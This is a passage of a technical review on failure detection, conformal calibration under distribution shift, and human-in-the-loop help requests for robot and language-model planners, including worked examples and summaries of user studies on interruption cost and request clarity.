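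In 6,000 simulated attempts with changed positions, surroundings or objects, the weight changes gave an average AUC of 86.6%, compared with 81.4% for sampling. Lee and Har also trained a physical arm to put a green cup in a box and tested it with a black cup. There, the weight changes gave an AUC of 86.2%, but a simpler measure of how unfamiliar the model's features were reached 94.8%. They set the alarm threshold using conformal prediction with a 5% limit on false alarms. With only 20 calibration attempts, the threshold is the highest calibration score.

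Another approach measures how far a situation is from the training demonstrations. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) does this with the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. Let $k$ be the similarity between two situations in the vision-language-action model's internal features, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With a single training example, the uncertainty would be about $1-k^2$, or 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9 and 0.99 at a similarity of 0.1. The full formula combines all the training examples. The method scored 500 starting situations in 0.8 minutes of computation, compared with 38.8 minutes for a method that measures disagreement between two separately trained models.

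Keller and colleagues used these scores to decide which starting situations to hand to a stronger model, which stood in for a human helper. The weaker model could keep 26% to 30% of the situations, depending on the version of the score, while combined success stayed within two percentage points of the stronger model's. Ranking situations by the number of training demonstrations for their task did slightly better, at 32%. The scores therefore mainly identified unfamiliar tasks. Within a task, using them to choose which attempts to hand over worked little better than chance. After some further training, 44% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between repeated attempts at the same starting situation, which no score calculated before the start can predict. When the experimenters altered images, instructions or other inputs, one version of the score worked better than the two-model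 method for choosing which attempts to hand over within a task.

SentryVLA monitors the model's internal state during an attempt and measures its distance from states in demonstrations or successful attempts, accounting for how much each feature normally varies. On 240 attempts by a physical UR5 arm, its AUC was 91.2%. In simulation, its results on unseen tasks ranged from 96.5% for one group to 58.1% for another, compared with 92.9% and 56.0% for the better version of SAFE. The alarm has no conformal guarantee because Lyu and colleagues choose its threshold from validation attempts.

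SentryVLA uses conformal prediction in a separate component that chooses among ten sampled movements. This component raised the success rate in simulation from 56% to 73%, but the conformal step could not have caused the gain because it adds the same number to every movement's score, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

### From an alarm to a handover

None of these six studies had a person take over after an alarm. Most let the robot finish, or used recordings, then checked whether the alarm would have been right.

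| Study | Signal | Physical robot | What followed an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zollo and Zemel | Probabilities of the chosen movement | None | Nothing |
| Gu and colleagues | Internal features linked to failure | Franka arm | Nothing |
| Francis-Meretzki and colleagues | Success predictions trained to match the next step | Recordings of Franka and WidowX arms | Nothing |
| Lee and Har | Disagreement between altered copies | TM5-900 arm | Nothing |
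| Keller and colleagues | Distance from training demonstrations | None | Handover to a stronger model, calculated from separate runs |
| Lyu and colleagues | Distance from normal internal states | UR5 arm | Robot halted |

Lyu and colleagues came closest to a handover. They ran 20 trials at the edge of the arm's workspace, and without the monitor every trial ended in a protective stop. With the monitor, the robot halted before a protective stop in 16 of 20 trials and triggered one in the other four. This is good evidence that the alarm can halt the robot in time, but not evidence about needless halts, because none of the unmonitored trials succeeded.

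Halting the robot is also easier than handing control to a person, who may take over halfway through a task and find the arm in an awkward position or the cup already on the floor. People did steer the arm in the UPS trials, so those trials are better evidence about human help than any of these detection scores.

### Why most alarms can be needless

Gu and colleagues write that when a score leaves the band, one can declare a failure "with nominal confidence $1-\alpha$", where $\alpha$ is the limit on false alarms. This reverses the guarantee. A 5% limit means that at most 5% of successful attempts set off the alarm, not that 95% of alarms are failures. If the robot fails in a share $r$ of attempts and the detector catches a share $d$ of the failures, the chance that an alarm is real is

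$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,\alpha}$$

The table shows what happens in 1,000 attempts if the detector catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successful attempts.

| Failures | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 75% |
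| 5 | 4 | 50 | 93% |

When the robot fails in 2% of attempts, three out of four requests for help are unnecessary. A failure rate this low is realistic for familiar tasks. In one of Lee and Har's simulated test groups, the robot succeeded in 97.8% of attempts even though the objects looked different from those in training.

This problem tends not to show up in tests of detectors because researchers deliberately collect many failures. Failures made up half of the attempts in the Franka and UR5 tests and 40% in the black-cup test. The problem also doesn't show up in balanced accuracy, a common measure that averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, because it would be 87.5% in every row of the table.

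The same detector therefore becomes less useful as the robot improves. If the robot fails on 2% of attempts, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6% for at least half of the alarms to be real. Calibrating a conformal threshold that strict requires at least 61 successful attempts, and the threshold would probably miss more failures.

False alarms are also hard to count once the robot is in use. If a person takes over at every alarm, nobody finds out which attempts would have succeeded. To measure the false-alarm rate, the operator would have to let the robot continue after some alarms, which is acceptable only where a failure does little harm.

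## When deployment differs from the calibration data

An engineer might calibrate a robot in a test kitchen and then sell it to a family with different dishes, cupboards and habits. The robot still uses the same threshold, but the guarantee no longer applies because the family's instructions come from a different source than the calibration scenarios. Such a difference, called a distribution shift, is also why SAFE's limit on false alarms could fail on unseen tasks.

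In the earlier example with 19 calibration scenarios, the prediction set still contains the correct action exactly when the new nonconformity score is at most $q$, the 18th smallest calibration score. The only step of the coverage proof that fails is the claim that the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. If the family's kitchen is harder for the planner, the score may fall in one of the last two places 40% of the time instead of 10%, which lowers coverage to 60%. In an easier kitchen, coverage rises above 90% and the robot asks more questions than it needs to.

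### What can change

The most obvious change is a new scene, with objects or layouts that the calibration set lacks. The planner may then give every candidate a low score, or give a wrong one a high score.

A different mix of familiar tasks can also lower coverage. Suppose 80% of calibration scenarios are about tidying and 20% about cooking, and the threshold gives 95% coverage for tidying and 70% for cooking. Overall coverage is then 90%. In a home where instructions are split evenly between the two, it falls to 82.5%, even though the robot is no worse at either task.

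Users' preferences can change too. If the family starts keeping its mugs in the cupboard instead of by the sink, the correct action changes while the instruction and camera images stay the same, so the robot cannot detect the change until someone corrects the robot.

Fourth, the model may change while the kitchen stays the same. Suppose the old model's first choice was right in 70% of scenarios, and it gave the correct action a confidence of at least 0.30 in 90% of them. The new model's first choice is right in 85% of scenarios, but it puts nearly all its confidence on that choice. If the threshold stays at 0.30, the robot becomes less reliable even though its model is more accurate, because coverage falls from 90% to 85%. The robot also almost never asks for help, so nearly every failure is now a wrong action.

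The engineer can fix this by running the new model on the saved calibration scenarios and computing a new threshold, as *CoFineLLM* does during training. If the model writes its own candidate actions, as in KnowNo, a person also has to label the new candidates. A new prompt or object detector requires the same steps.

Finally, the robot's own behaviour can cause a shift. A user who tires of questions about bowls may start saying "the plastic bowl", and a pedestrian who would cross in front of a slow car may wait for a fast one. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses a version of this problem called feedback covariate shift, in which new inputs depend on data the system has already used. KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks, which accounts for the robot's influence on later steps of the same task if people answer correctly, but not for changes in people's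 behaviour over weeks of use.

### How far coverage can fall

A simple bound applies to all these changes. Let $P$ be the distribution of calibration scenarios, including their correct actions, and $Q$ the distribution in use. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event $A$:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Coverage can fall by at most this distance:

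$$\text{coverage under } Q \;\ge\; \text{coverage under } P - d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives a short proof. For any fixed threshold, coverage is the probability of an event, namely that the prediction set contains the correct action, so it differs between $P$ and $Q$ by at most $d_{TV}$. The same bound holds after averaging over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn.

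Suppose 20% of the scenarios in a new home are of a kind that never occurred in calibration, and the prediction set never contains the correct action for them. The other 80% are like the calibration scenarios, with 90% coverage. Overall coverage is then

$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 0\% = 72\%$$

The failure rate has nearly tripled, from 10% to 28%. The total variation distance is 0.2, so the bound guarantees only 70% coverage, which means a failure rate of up to 30%. This limit is two points above the actual rate because it covers the worst case, in which the new scenarios replace only ones where the robot would have succeeded.

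The harm from the extra failures depends on the planner's scores. The robot stops if the prediction set is empty, but it carries out a wrong action if the planner is confident in that action.

The bound can be far too pessimistic. In the family that cooks more, the total variation distance is 0.3, but coverage fell by only 7.5 points. Blue tiles in every scene could raise the distance to 1, even if the planner ignores tiles. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) therefore also states its bounds in terms of the model's errors, which leave out differences that don't affect its predictions. An engineer can do the same with nonconformity scores, but calculating them for the new home requires labelled scenarios from that home, which the engineer could use to measure coverage directly.

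### Giving some examples more weight

If only the mix of scenarios has changed, the engineer can correct for it by making the calibration set resemble the new mix. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration scenario a weight equal to its likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common such a scenario is in use than in calibration:

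$$w(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} w(x_j) + w(x_{N+1})}$$

The threshold $q$ is the smallest score for which the calibration scenarios scoring $q$ or less have shares $p_i$ that sum to at least $1-\varepsilon$. The new scenario's share goes to an infinite score, which serves the same purpose as the "+1" in the ordinary formula.

In the example, tidying scenarios get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and cooking scenarios get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With 400 calibration scenarios, the 80 about cooking together now count as much as the 320 about tidying. This raises $q$, and average coverage returns to at least 90%.

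Relying heavily on a few examples makes the threshold less stable. Tibshirani and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which is 256 here instead of 400.

"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" reports a test of weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wings, with results averaged over 5,000 random splits. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, though coverage varied more from split to split. The experimenters created the shift themselves, so they knew the exact weights.

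A robot's engineer would have to estimate the weights from unlabelled scenarios in the new home, and the guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are. The method also assumes that the correct action for a given scenario has not changed, so it cannot account for new preferences. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that weighting is practical mainly when the weights depend only on the scenario or only on the correct action, because the engineer can then estimate them without knowing how scenarios and correct actions are related.

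The calibration data must also include every kind of scenario that occurs in use, because weighting cannot make up for missing examples. The formula handles scenarios that were merely rare in calibration sensibly. For example, if the calibration weights sum to 400 and the target is 90%, a new scenario with a weight above about 44 makes $q$ infinite, so the robot keeps every candidate and asks for help. But estimates of the ratio are least reliable for rare scenarios, where this response matters most.

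Correia and Louizos also use unlabelled scenarios, but to estimate the range of possible nonconformity scores. The correct candidate in a new scenario is unknown, but the robot has a confidence score for each one. In the earlier microwave scene, confidence ranged from 0.02 to 0.48, so the correct action's nonconformity score must lie between 0.52 and 0.98. Together, the ranges from many scenarios limit the possible distributions of new scores, and the software chooses weights that reduce the worst possible loss of coverage. With ranges this wide, the limits are loose. The experiments used corrupted photographs and wildlife-camera images, not robots.

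Gradual change needs less information. Barber and colleagues fix the weights in advance, for example by giving an example from $k$ days ago a weight of $0.99^k$. Suppose a person has labelled one scenario a day for 400 days, and the total variation distance between today and $k$ days ago is at most $0.0005k$. If the scenarios are independent, coverage can fall by at most

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k \cdot 2 \times 0.0005k}{1+\sum_k w_k}$$

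This is 20 points with equal weights and about 9 with declining weights. The engineer doesn't have to know what is changing, only that recent examples are more relevant. If nothing changes, the guarantee still holds in full, unlike with estimated likelihood ratios. However, an abrupt change, such as a move to a new home, makes all the old examples equally irrelevant.

### A margin for a limited shift

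An engineer who can't estimate the shift may still be able to put an upper limit $\rho$ on its size. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, use this approach to predict whether a system will violate its safety requirements. They tested it on a simulated robot arm, without a language model. For total variation distance, their correction amounts to raising the calibration target by $\rho$. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, with

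$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon+\rho) \rceil$$

With 400 examples, an 85% coverage target and a shift limit of 0.10, $k$ rises from 341 to 381. If the shift stays within that limit, average coverage stays at or above 85%.

This margin makes the robot ask more questions even if no shift occurs. With an 85% target, the method can protect against a shift of 0.15 or more only by keeping every candidate. That is reasonable, because if 20% of scenarios could be entirely new and the robot cannot recognise them, it can only be sure of meeting its target by always asking.

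The limit $\rho$ must also come from outside the calibration data, which contain no information about it. Two recent planning methods derive it from a model of what causes the shift. Both respond to uncertainty by keeping the vehicle or robot further from other people, and neither uses a language model or asks a person for help.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers pedestrians who react to a car. The car starts with a safety radius around each pedestrian's predicted path that is large enough for the way it currently drives. It drives this way many times, and conformal prediction turns the observed prediction errors into a tighter radius. Using that radius would change how the car drives, and therefore how pedestrians walk, so the method adds a margin proportional to the planned change in driving.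 If the calibrated radius is 1.2 metres and the new driving could move a pedestrian's path by up to 0.3 metres, the next radius is 1.5 metres. The car then collects new data and repeats the process.

This requires a starting radius that is known to be safe and a limit on how strongly pedestrians react. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues report that safety held and the updates settled in two studies, one with a car and pedestrians and one with a quadcopter.

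In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that the shift depends on something the robot can observe, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce artificial examples for any density, calibrate on examples for the current density, and add a margin for differences between artificial and real behaviour. In a crowd simulator, this method had fewer safety violations than calibrating once on fixed data. The margin was necessary even when the artificial data were close to the real data.

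A similar method might help a language-model planner if the number of objects in view predicts how difficult a scene is. But the artificial examples would also need correct labels, which are harder to generate for a person's wishes than for a pedestrian's path.

### Learning from each miss

Adaptive conformal inference, from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, needs no knowledge of the shift at all. The software adjusts the error level after every decision:

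$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \gamma(\varepsilon - \text{error}_t)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the user wants, $\varepsilon_t$ is the level used for decision $t$, and $\text{error}_t$ is 1 if the prediction set missed the correct action and 0 otherwise. The step size $\gamma$ determines how quickly the level changes. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next prediction set more inclusive, and each success raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when there is one miss for every nine successes, which is the 10% error rate the user wants.

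The proof relies on the fact that the level cannot drift far. Below 0, the robot keeps every candidate and cannot miss, so the level rises again. Above 1, it keeps none and always misses, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, and adding up $T$ updates gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{error}_t - \varepsilon\right| \le \frac{\max(\varepsilon_1, 1-\varepsilon_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

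This bound holds for any sequence of scenarios, even one chosen by an adversary. But with the values above and a starting level of 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T, which takes 3,620 decisions to fall to five percentage points, or about four months at 30 decisions a day. A step size of 0.05 reduces this to 380 decisions, but three misses in a row would then make the robot ask every time.

The guarantee also covers only the long-run average. A robot that kept all its candidates nine times out of ten and none the tenth time would have exactly 90% coverage, but its questions would be unrelated to the difficulty of the task. After a sudden shift, a robot with 400 calibration examples and the smaller step size could miss 22 times in a row before the level was low enough to make it keep every candidate.

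Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. Its coverage over two-year periods stayed near 90%, while coverage with a fixed level moved far from 90%, for instance for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They examined 12 stocks and reported that the adaptive method did well on all of them. They showed results for four, which they chose because the fixed level clearly failed on them.

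Some robots can check their own predictions without human help. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated car that predicts how close other cars will come and can check each prediction moments later. When its predictions get worse, the calibrated margin grows, and if it exceeds a limit, the car switches from a fast driving policy to a safe one.

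Each trial ended at a collision or after 40 seconds. At the speeds used in training, up to 30 metres per second, the fast policy lasted 33.6 seconds on average and the switching car 38.7. When the maximum speed rose to 50 metres per second, the fast policy lasted 13.3 seconds, while the switching car lasted 34.9 by driving at an average of 25 metres per second instead of 36. A household robot could respond to a growing margin by asking a person for help instead of slowing down.

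### Feedback when the robot acts alone

A household robot often cannot check whether its decisions were right. If it asks which bowl to use, the answer shows whether the prediction set contained the right one. But if it acts without asking and the person says nothing, the choice may have been right, or the person may not have noticed the mistake yet. The adaptive method therefore lacks information about the decisions the robot makes without asking, where it could overstep.

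Suppose a robot's prediction sets are meant to contain the correct action 90% of the time. Over 100 decisions, the robot asks for help in 50 and acts alone in 50. The correct action is missing from five of the sets when it asks and from ten when it acts alone, so the true miss rate is 15%. If the software updates its threshold only from decisions where the robot asked, it records five misses in 50, which matches the 10% the user allowed, and on average it leaves the threshold unchanged. If it also counts the human's silence as approval when the robot acts alone, it records five misses in 100 and makes the robot ask even less often.

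Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, address this problem with a method called ConformalDAgger. It does not use a language model. The robot learns movements from a person's demonstrations and builds an interval around each movement it predicts. If the interval is too wide, the robot asks the person to take over. The person also steps in at random, which provides feedback on decisions the robot would have made alone. The software updates the interval's width $q$ only when feedback arrives:

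$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\gamma_t}{p_t}(\text{error}_t - \varepsilon)\,\text{obs}_t$$

Here $\text{obs}_t$ is 1 if the person gives feedback and 0 otherwise, and $p_t$ is the probability of feedback at time $t$. Dividing by $p_t$ makes up for the missing observations. If a person checks 20% of decisions of some type, each check counts five times, once for itself and four times for decisions that nobody checked.

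This correction works on average over the random checks. In a run where nobody happened to check, the interval would never change. The correction also fails if people mostly step in when they see a mistake, unless the software can account for how their chance of stepping in varies. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the long-run guarantee is of limited use for robots that operate for a finite time, so they also rely on experiments.

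In the main simulation, a robot moved a cup to a goal, and the simulated expert changed the goal in the fifth of 15 rounds. The expert stepped in at random about 20% of the time. In the round of the change, human intervention rose to about 60% of the time with ConformalDAgger but stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger, which has the robot ask for help when several copies of the control network disagree. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 40% and settled at about 20%, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 100% and settled at about 40%. After retraining, the ConformalDAgger robot followed the new goal more closely.

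EnsembleDAgger's networks all learned from demonstrations of the old goal, so their predictions can agree and still be wrong about the new one. EnsembleDAgger did about as well as ConformalDAgger when nothing changed, and also when the experimenters moved the robot's starting position, which changed the networks' input. ConformalDAgger's clear advantage was therefore in detecting that the person's goal had changed.

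Zhao and colleagues also trained a physical arm to wipe a line off a whiteboard. After 50 demonstrations with straight strokes, the person switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger's requests then totaled up to about 35 time steps of human control, clearly more than with straight strokes, while EnsembleDAgger's rose only slightly. After retraining, ConformalDAgger produced a more distinct zigzag. This is good evidence that the method can detect a changed preference on a real robot, but weak evidence about coverage. Even in simulation, the miss rate settled at 20%, twice the limit the researchers set for the physical arm.

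The random checks are easier to apply to language-model planners than the rest of the method is. A person could review a random 10% of the decisions the robot makes alone, perhaps from a recording at the end of the day. The checks would take time and could come too late to prevent harm, but they would show how often the robot oversteps.

### Tests without any correction

Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo, a calibrated planner, under new conditions while keeping the 85% target and the original calibration. One test set had unfamiliar objects and instructions. Another had only unambiguous instructions, and a third had only ambiguous ones, whereas the calibration set mixed both.

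| Test instructions | Number | GPT-3.5: success | GPT-3.5: help rate | GPT-4: success | GPT-4: help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the calibration set | 200 | 83.0% | 74.5% | 83.0% | 72.0% |
| New scenes | 100 | 80.0% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 61.0% |
| Only unambiguous | 200 | 90.5% | 67.0% | 95.0% | 36.5% |
| Only ambiguous | 200 | 84.5% | 86.5% | 93.5% | 85.5% |

100 tasks are too few to detect a moderate loss, so the success rates on new scenes are less reassuring than they look. If the true success rate is 85%, the observed rate in 100 tasks will typically differ from it by about 3.6 points. A result of 80% is therefore compatible with no loss, but also with a large one, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 87%. For GPT-4's 85%, the interval runs from about 76% to 91%.

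The help rates changed more than the success rates. On new scenes, the help rate rose by 11.5 points with GPT-3.5 and fell by 11 points with GPT-4. The rise is larger than chance would usually produce, while the fall is borderline. An operator can track the help rate without labels and treat a sudden change as a warning that conditions have shifted. This method will miss some shifts, because a new preference can leave the help rate unchanged.

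Asking more questions did not ensure that the correct action was among the options offered. GPT-3.5's prediction set had more than one option in 86 of the 100 new tasks, and it failed on 20 tasks overall. Even if it failed on all of the other 14 tasks, at least six of its questions left out the correct action.

GPT-4's success rates in a test with only unambiguous instructions and a test with only ambiguous ones were within 1.5 percentage points of each other, but it asked for help more than twice as often when the instructions were ambiguous. All its questions about unambiguous instructions were unnecessary, and over a third of the users giving those instructions would have had to answer one.

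These two tests also differed from the original in something besides the mix. If ambiguity were the only difference, GPT-4's 83% on the original test would lie between its 93.5% and 95% on the two separate sets, but it is more than ten points below both. The separate sets must have been easier in some other way, so their high success rates are weak evidence of what happens when only the mix changes.

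Success rates fell more on new scenes for planners without calibration. With GPT-4, the direct version of IntroPlan fell from 99.5% success to 92%, a drop too large to attribute to chance. It still succeeded more often than KnowNo, which had a target of only 85%. Liang and colleagues report no results on these three sets for the conformal version of IntroPlan, so the tests do not show whether better reasoning helps a calibrated planner keep its coverage.

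*CoFineLLM* includes a test on 80 missions in an unfamiliar setting. The new grid was three by five instead of six by six, and its objects were traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. The kinds of mission and the 95% target stayed the same.

| Fine-tuning | Coverage: familiar | Coverage: unfamiliar | Help rate: familiar | Help rate: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 98.7% | 95.1% | 12.7% | 11.7% |
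| CoFineLLM | 98.7% | 98.1% | 9.7% | 6.0% |

Coverage stayed above the 95% target for both models, but it had started well above it. With ordinary fine-tuning, coverage fell by 3.6 points, which would have put a model that started at exactly 95% below the target.

With only 80 missions, chance could again affect the observed rate considerably. If the true rate were 95%, the observed rate would typically differ from it by about 2.4 points. CoFineLLM's 98.1% corresponds to between one and two failures. With two failures, the true rate could be as low as 91%, below the target.

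The new grid may also have been easier. It has 15 cells instead of 36, so missions probably take fewer steps, which gives the prediction set fewer chances to miss the correct action. The planner asked for help on a smaller share of steps and completed more missions without asking at all, which fits this explanation. The same threshold could fail on a larger grid.

If coverage holds in such a test, that is evidence about one new environment. The bound allows coverage in the next one to fall by as much as the total variation distance, and the test doesn't limit that distance. For example, Feliren and colleagues' navigation models mostly missed their coverage target for whole routes in new buildings.

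The most direct remedy is to label some scenarios from the new home and calibrate again. At the speed Ren and colleagues labelled their examples, 100 scenarios take a little over 20 minutes. With an 85% target, coverage would typically be within about 3.5 percentage points of 85%. The engineer would not have to estimate a likelihood ratio or guess the size of the shift. The new threshold is valid until the family, the model or the kitchen changes again.

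## Studies of the people who are asked

A robot's help rate, the share of decisions for which it asks for help, doesn't show how much it burdens people. A robot that asks about 20 of 100 decisions has a help rate of 20%. If each question takes five seconds to answer, all 20 take less than two minutes. If the person has to walk over and spend three minutes freeing a stuck arm each time, they take an hour. The help rate also doesn't reflect what the person was doing when the robot asked, whether they understood the question, or how much harm a wrong answer could do.

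The simulated users in most of the planner experiments answered immediately and never made a mistake. Studies with real people are fewer and mostly small, and many involve no robot.

### Timing and attention

In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) gave 50 people a series of computer tasks that took about 30 seconds each, such as adding four numbers or answering questions about a passage. From time to time an extra task of about 20 seconds appeared, in which participants chose a headline for a news story or decided whether to trade a share. Half the participants got the extra tasks in the middle of a main task, and the other half got the same ones between main tasks.

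The interrupted group took 3% to 27% longer, made twice as many errors, reported 31% to 106% more annoyance and had twice the rise in anxiety. Both groups had the same work, so the timing must explain the difference. A robot that can wait a few seconds for the person to finish something could therefore annoy people much less at the same help rate.

*Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023) tested questions from a physical robot. Each of 30 students memorised ten words, walked to one of four workstations and wrote them down there. The robot had to bring a pen of the right colour for that station, and on the way it asked where the student was going. A hidden operator controlled the robot. Each student did one round without a question and 15 with one. The questions varied in wording, timing and distance.

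Students recalled about 75% of the words whether or not the robot asked them a question. Only one of 27 comparisons with the question-free round showed a significant difference, and with that many comparisons, one is likely to do so by chance. But students rated the robot as less helpful when it asked, usually by less than a point on a five-point scale. They found it significantly more distracting when it asked an open question ("What station are you going to?") or spoke from five metres away. Yes-or-no questions were not significantly more distracting than silence, which is some reason to offer a person a few candidate actions instead of asking what to do.

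Asking at the start of the walk was no better or worse than asking in the middle. The students were remembering ten words at both moments, so neither was a real break between tasks, and the result need not conflict with Bailey and Konstan. The robot brought the right pen whatever the student answered, so the experiment could measure how annoying a question was but not whether it helped.

Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026) cite both experiments in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* to argue that the burden on a person depends on how a robot interacts with them as well as how often. That seems right, but they also write that timing, content and distance all affected task performance in the pen experiment, which is not what Mannem and colleagues found.

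Attention also limits how many robots one person can help, a constraint that Olsen and Goodrich described in 2003. Suppose each robot asks six questions an hour and each answer takes a minute on average. One robot then uses 10% of the person's time, so ten robots would use all of it. Long waits start well before that, because questions sometimes arrive together. If they arrive at random and the answering times follow an exponential distribution, the average wait before the person turns to a question is

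$$\text{wait} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \text{average answering time}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the person's time that the questions take up. With five robots the wait is one minute, with eight it is four minutes and with nine it is nine minutes. (Real waits would be somewhat shorter, since a robot that is waiting for an answer does not think of new questions, but it does no work either.) A reduction in the help rate that a single household would hardly notice could be worth a lot to an operator with eight robots.

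### How people judge a robot that asks

People might think less of a robot that asks for help. *VADER* (Ahn, Gonzalez Arenas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a planner from some of the researchers behind SayCan. VADER uses a vision-language model to check whether each step is possible and whether it worked. If either check fails, the language model can choose "ask for help" as its next step.

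Nineteen volunteers came to an office kitchen, where a robot had to clear a table but two chairs blocked its way. Each volunteer met, in varying order, a version of the robot that asked for the chairs to be moved and one that did not. Afterwards they rated eight statements on a seven-point scale, and 18 volunteers completed every questionnaire.

Only one of the eight ratings differed significantly between the two versions of the robot. When the robot asked for help, volunteers agreed more that they had been able to help it (4.42 compared with 1.53). This was almost inevitable, because the other version gave them no reason to help. Trust in the robot and willingness to work with it again did not differ significantly. Ahn and colleagues conclude that asking did not make the robot seem incompetent, but with 18 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.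 It also found no significant difference in how successful the robot seemed, even though the version that asked always finished the task and the other never could.

VADER's slowness may have offset some of the credit. Its runs took over 15 minutes, against about five for the robot that gave up, and it spent more than 65% of that time waiting for the language model. A person who has agreed to help may have to stand next to a motionless robot for minutes, and the help rate does not measure this wait either.

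How a robot asks also matters, at least with strangers. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch, 2024) tested three ways of asking with 24 people, who met a delivery robot in virtual reality. The robot needed them to step aside, press the button at a crossing or push it free. It spoke, showed an emotion or projected a simple game onto the pavement that people could play by helping. The game made people more willing to help, especially when helping took more effort. Participants found the spoken request less polite and more uncomfortable, while the emotional display aroused sympathy but lowered their trust in the robot's competence.

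### Requests that people can follow

A person may be willing to help but not understand the robot's question. If a robot asks whether to use "the melamine bowl or the borosilicate one", many people would have to guess, even if the prediction set contains exactly the right options.

In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a browser game. Sixty-two people played the robot and wrote requests for help. Another 178 read the requests and tried to carry them out, for example by driving the robot to a hidden goal, finding an object in a building or connecting two of the robot's parts. These readers could not ask questions. The study called people "experts" if the game showed them useful information, such as the names of the parts, and "novices" if it did not, regardless of their experience with robots.

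At least one expert and one novice tried to follow the same text for each of 321 requests. Experts succeeded 76.9% of the time and novices 60.1%. Most statistical tests supported this gap, but a comparison of each person's overall success rate fell just short of significance. The gap was widest in the repair task, where the parts had invented names such as "Vornak" and the wording mattered a lot.

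| How the request described the parts | Requests | Experts succeeded | Novices succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 19 | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Name and appearance | 43 | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| Appearance only | 43 | 85.7% | 68.8% |

The people who wrote the requests chose their own wording, so better writers may also have mentioned colour and shape more often. Still, someone who sees only unlabelled parts cannot tell which one is the Vornak, and this most likely explains the 7.3% success rate. Adding a description did not seem to hurt the experts' performance.

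Novices also found the work harder, averaging 47.4 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 37.7 for experts. In both groups, people who rated a request as clearer reported a lower workload (correlations of −0.68 for novices and −0.60 for experts).

Ekpo and colleagues then had three language models write the requests: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each wrote one request for each of eight scenes, and 70 people made 560 attempts to follow them. Experts succeeded 73.9% of the time and novices 57.5%. In all four tasks, novices did better with these requests than with human-written ones (63% compared with 46% in the repair task, for instance). But this comparison is between two separate studies, and the models wrote only 24 requests. Experts still outperformed novices by 16 points, and the study did not test whether a model would write better requests if it were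 given information about what its listener could see.

Choosing requests to suit everybody can narrow the gap between experts and novices but make experts less successful. Ekpo and colleagues compared two rules for picking the best human-written request in each scene. With a rule based only on the task information in the text, experts succeeded 87.5% of the time and novices 25%. With a rule that also used a prediction of how listeners in general would do, both groups succeeded 62.5% of the time. These figures come from only eight requests per rule. On a real robot, it might be simpler to let people ask what an unfamiliar term means.

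### When people choose the wrong option

KnowNo's guarantee of task success assumes that the person picks the correct action whenever the robot offers it. To see how much depends on this, suppose a robot is right alone in 30% of tasks and asks with the right option present in 55%. If people always choose correctly, it succeeds in 85% of tasks. If they choose correctly 90% of the time, it succeeds in

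$$30\% + 0.9 \times 55\% = 79.5\%$$

The missing 5.5 points are all cases where the robot does the wrong thing with a person's approval. Coverage is still exactly 85%, so checking the prediction sets would not reveal any problem.

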